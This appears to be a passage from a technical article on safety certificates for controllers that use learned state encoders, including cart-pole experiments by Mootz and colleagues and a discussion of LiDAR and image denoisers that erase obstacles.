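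For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues turn this into a test that designers can run before training a controller or choosing a barrier. The test checks whether h changes along any growing direction of the state that never shows up in z. If h doesn't change along any such direction, D is finite and every barrier that meets the conditions of the bound carries over. If it does, no continuous certificate exists. Both results assume that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden part is on the borderline between growth and decay. The negative result also requires a starting region with some width and a run on which h does not grow without limit.

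The controller cannot compensate when a system fails the test. Two states that always share a description always receive the same action, so the difference between them evolves as it would without control. Adding memory to the controller does not help, because the two histories are identical.

A finite D can still be too large to be useful. In another calculation with the same system, Mootz and colleagues hold x₁ at 0.5, let x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8, and vary the decay rate a. With b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, x₂ settles at 0.5/a.

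| Decay rate a of the hidden variable | Barrier value 1 − z | Lowest true safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 or below | 0.5 | no limit |

The barrier value is the same in every row. When a = 0.25, the hidden variable is stable, so a certificate exists, but a filter using the uncorrected barrier would still let the system become unsafe.

### Learned encoders for a cart and pole

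Mootz and colleagues also tested the two margins on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the middle of its track, so h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is its position. Their first encoder, designed by hand, keeps the pole's angle and rate of rotation and drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on the two values the encoder keeps and the force on the cart, so a controller can balance the pole using those values alone.

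Two runs began with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians. In the first, the cart started at rest in the middle of the track. In the second, it started 1.5 metres from the middle, moving at 0.5 metres per second. The two runs had identical descriptions and model errors throughout, but the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 seconds in the first run and 1.8 seconds in the second.

The researchers then trained 60 small encoders that compress the four state variables into two numbers. All 60 learned to predict how those numbers change and to support a controller that imitates an expert. Half also had a safety readout, a training goal that requires the cart's position to be recoverable from the two numbers. Both groups imitated the expert equally well.

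| | Without safety readout | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovering the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for model error | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimate of D | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a useful bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is useful here if the barrier's largest value exceeds the sum of the two margins, so that some states remain in the certified set. Model error did not show which encoders had useful bounds. Its range overlapped between the encoders with useful bounds and those without, and its average was higher for those with them. The estimates of D did not overlap between the two groups. In terms of the cart's position, the median estimate was about 1.6 metres for the encoders without useful bounds and about 6 centimetres for those with them.

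The count depends on the barrier's rate α, which the designer chooses. The table uses α = 4. With α = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the readout had a useful bound, because the margin for model error is four times as large. The others had no useful bound at any of the four rates tested. Fourteen of the 29 also failed the barrier condition on their own model.

These results don't show that the safety readout made the cart safer. The controller kept the cart on the track in 59 of the 60 cases. The exception, which the table leaves out, used an encoder without the readout. The barrier value was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

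Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins from sampled runs, so even the useful bounds are not proofs. They did not build a safety filter, and their encoders received the exact state instead of images. It would take a larger test of image-based filters to show whether D is as informative for them.

Some related evidence supports training on safety directly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three designs: a safety check added to a finished world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The design with the separate encoder blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

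### Denoisers that erase obstacles

This paragraph is an inference from Mootz and colleagues' result, since they do not discuss denoisers. A denoiser can turn different scenes into the same output, even though its output usually has as many numbers as its input. Suppose it cleans LiDAR scans by removing isolated points, which come from raindrops on one road and a thin post on another. If it removes the points in both scans, the controller receives the same scan of an empty road, and any monitor that uses only the cleaned scan will return the same verdict for both roads.

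Unlike in the impossibility example, a certificate may exist in principle here if safety is the distance to the nearest obstacle, because that distance cannot fall below zero. But the certificate would have to treat every road that looks empty as possibly blocked, so the car could never move. In the bound, D would be as large as the barrier's whole range, as it was for the encoders without a safety readout.

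A post may also return more points as the car gets closer. If the denoiser then stops removing the post, the hidden information reappears, as it does when c is not zero. Safety depends on whether this happens while the car still has room to stop.

Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, found that LiDAR filters for rain and snow can also remove real objects. They tested filters that use statistical rules instead of learning. At a railway level crossing with simulated rain, the DSOR filter kept the vehicle and pedestrians but removed the signal towers completely. On real snow data, 17% of the points DSOR removed belonged to real objects, compared with 53% for another filter, DDIOR, and 9% for their own filter, which also uses the brightness of each return.

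Learned image restorers can also hide objects from a detector. In *TaskGuard*, Pham (2026) restored 2,400 artificially corrupted photographs and ran an object detector before and after. Restoration helped on average, but in 18.1% of cases it lowered the detection score for the image or made the detector miss more objects. In one example, the detector correctly identified a cow in a rainy image but labelled it a horse after the rain was removed. A worse detection doesn't prove that the restorer has mapped two different scenes to the same image, since the information may still be there in a form the detector can't use.

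The impossibility result covers only monitors that work from the front end's output, so a monitor that also receives the raw reading may do better. In *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020), a network deliberately erases patches of the road and fills them in to match the road around them, which usually removes any obstacle. Comparing the result with the original image then shows where the obstacle was. In rain, however, comparing a denoiser's output with the raw image would also pick out the raindrops that the denoiser was right to remove.

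Pham's system likewise uses both versions of the image to decide whether to keep the restored one. On types of corruption it had not trained on, it reduced the share of harmful restorations from 18.3% to 11.6%.

A designer could also estimate D for a denoiser before using it, as Mootz and colleagues did for their encoders. They searched for pairs of recorded states with nearly identical descriptions and measured how much true safety differed within each pair. For a denoiser, the pairs would be scenes with and without an obstacle that give nearly the same cleaned output. This search can find dangerous pairs, but it cannot rule out others missing from the recordings.
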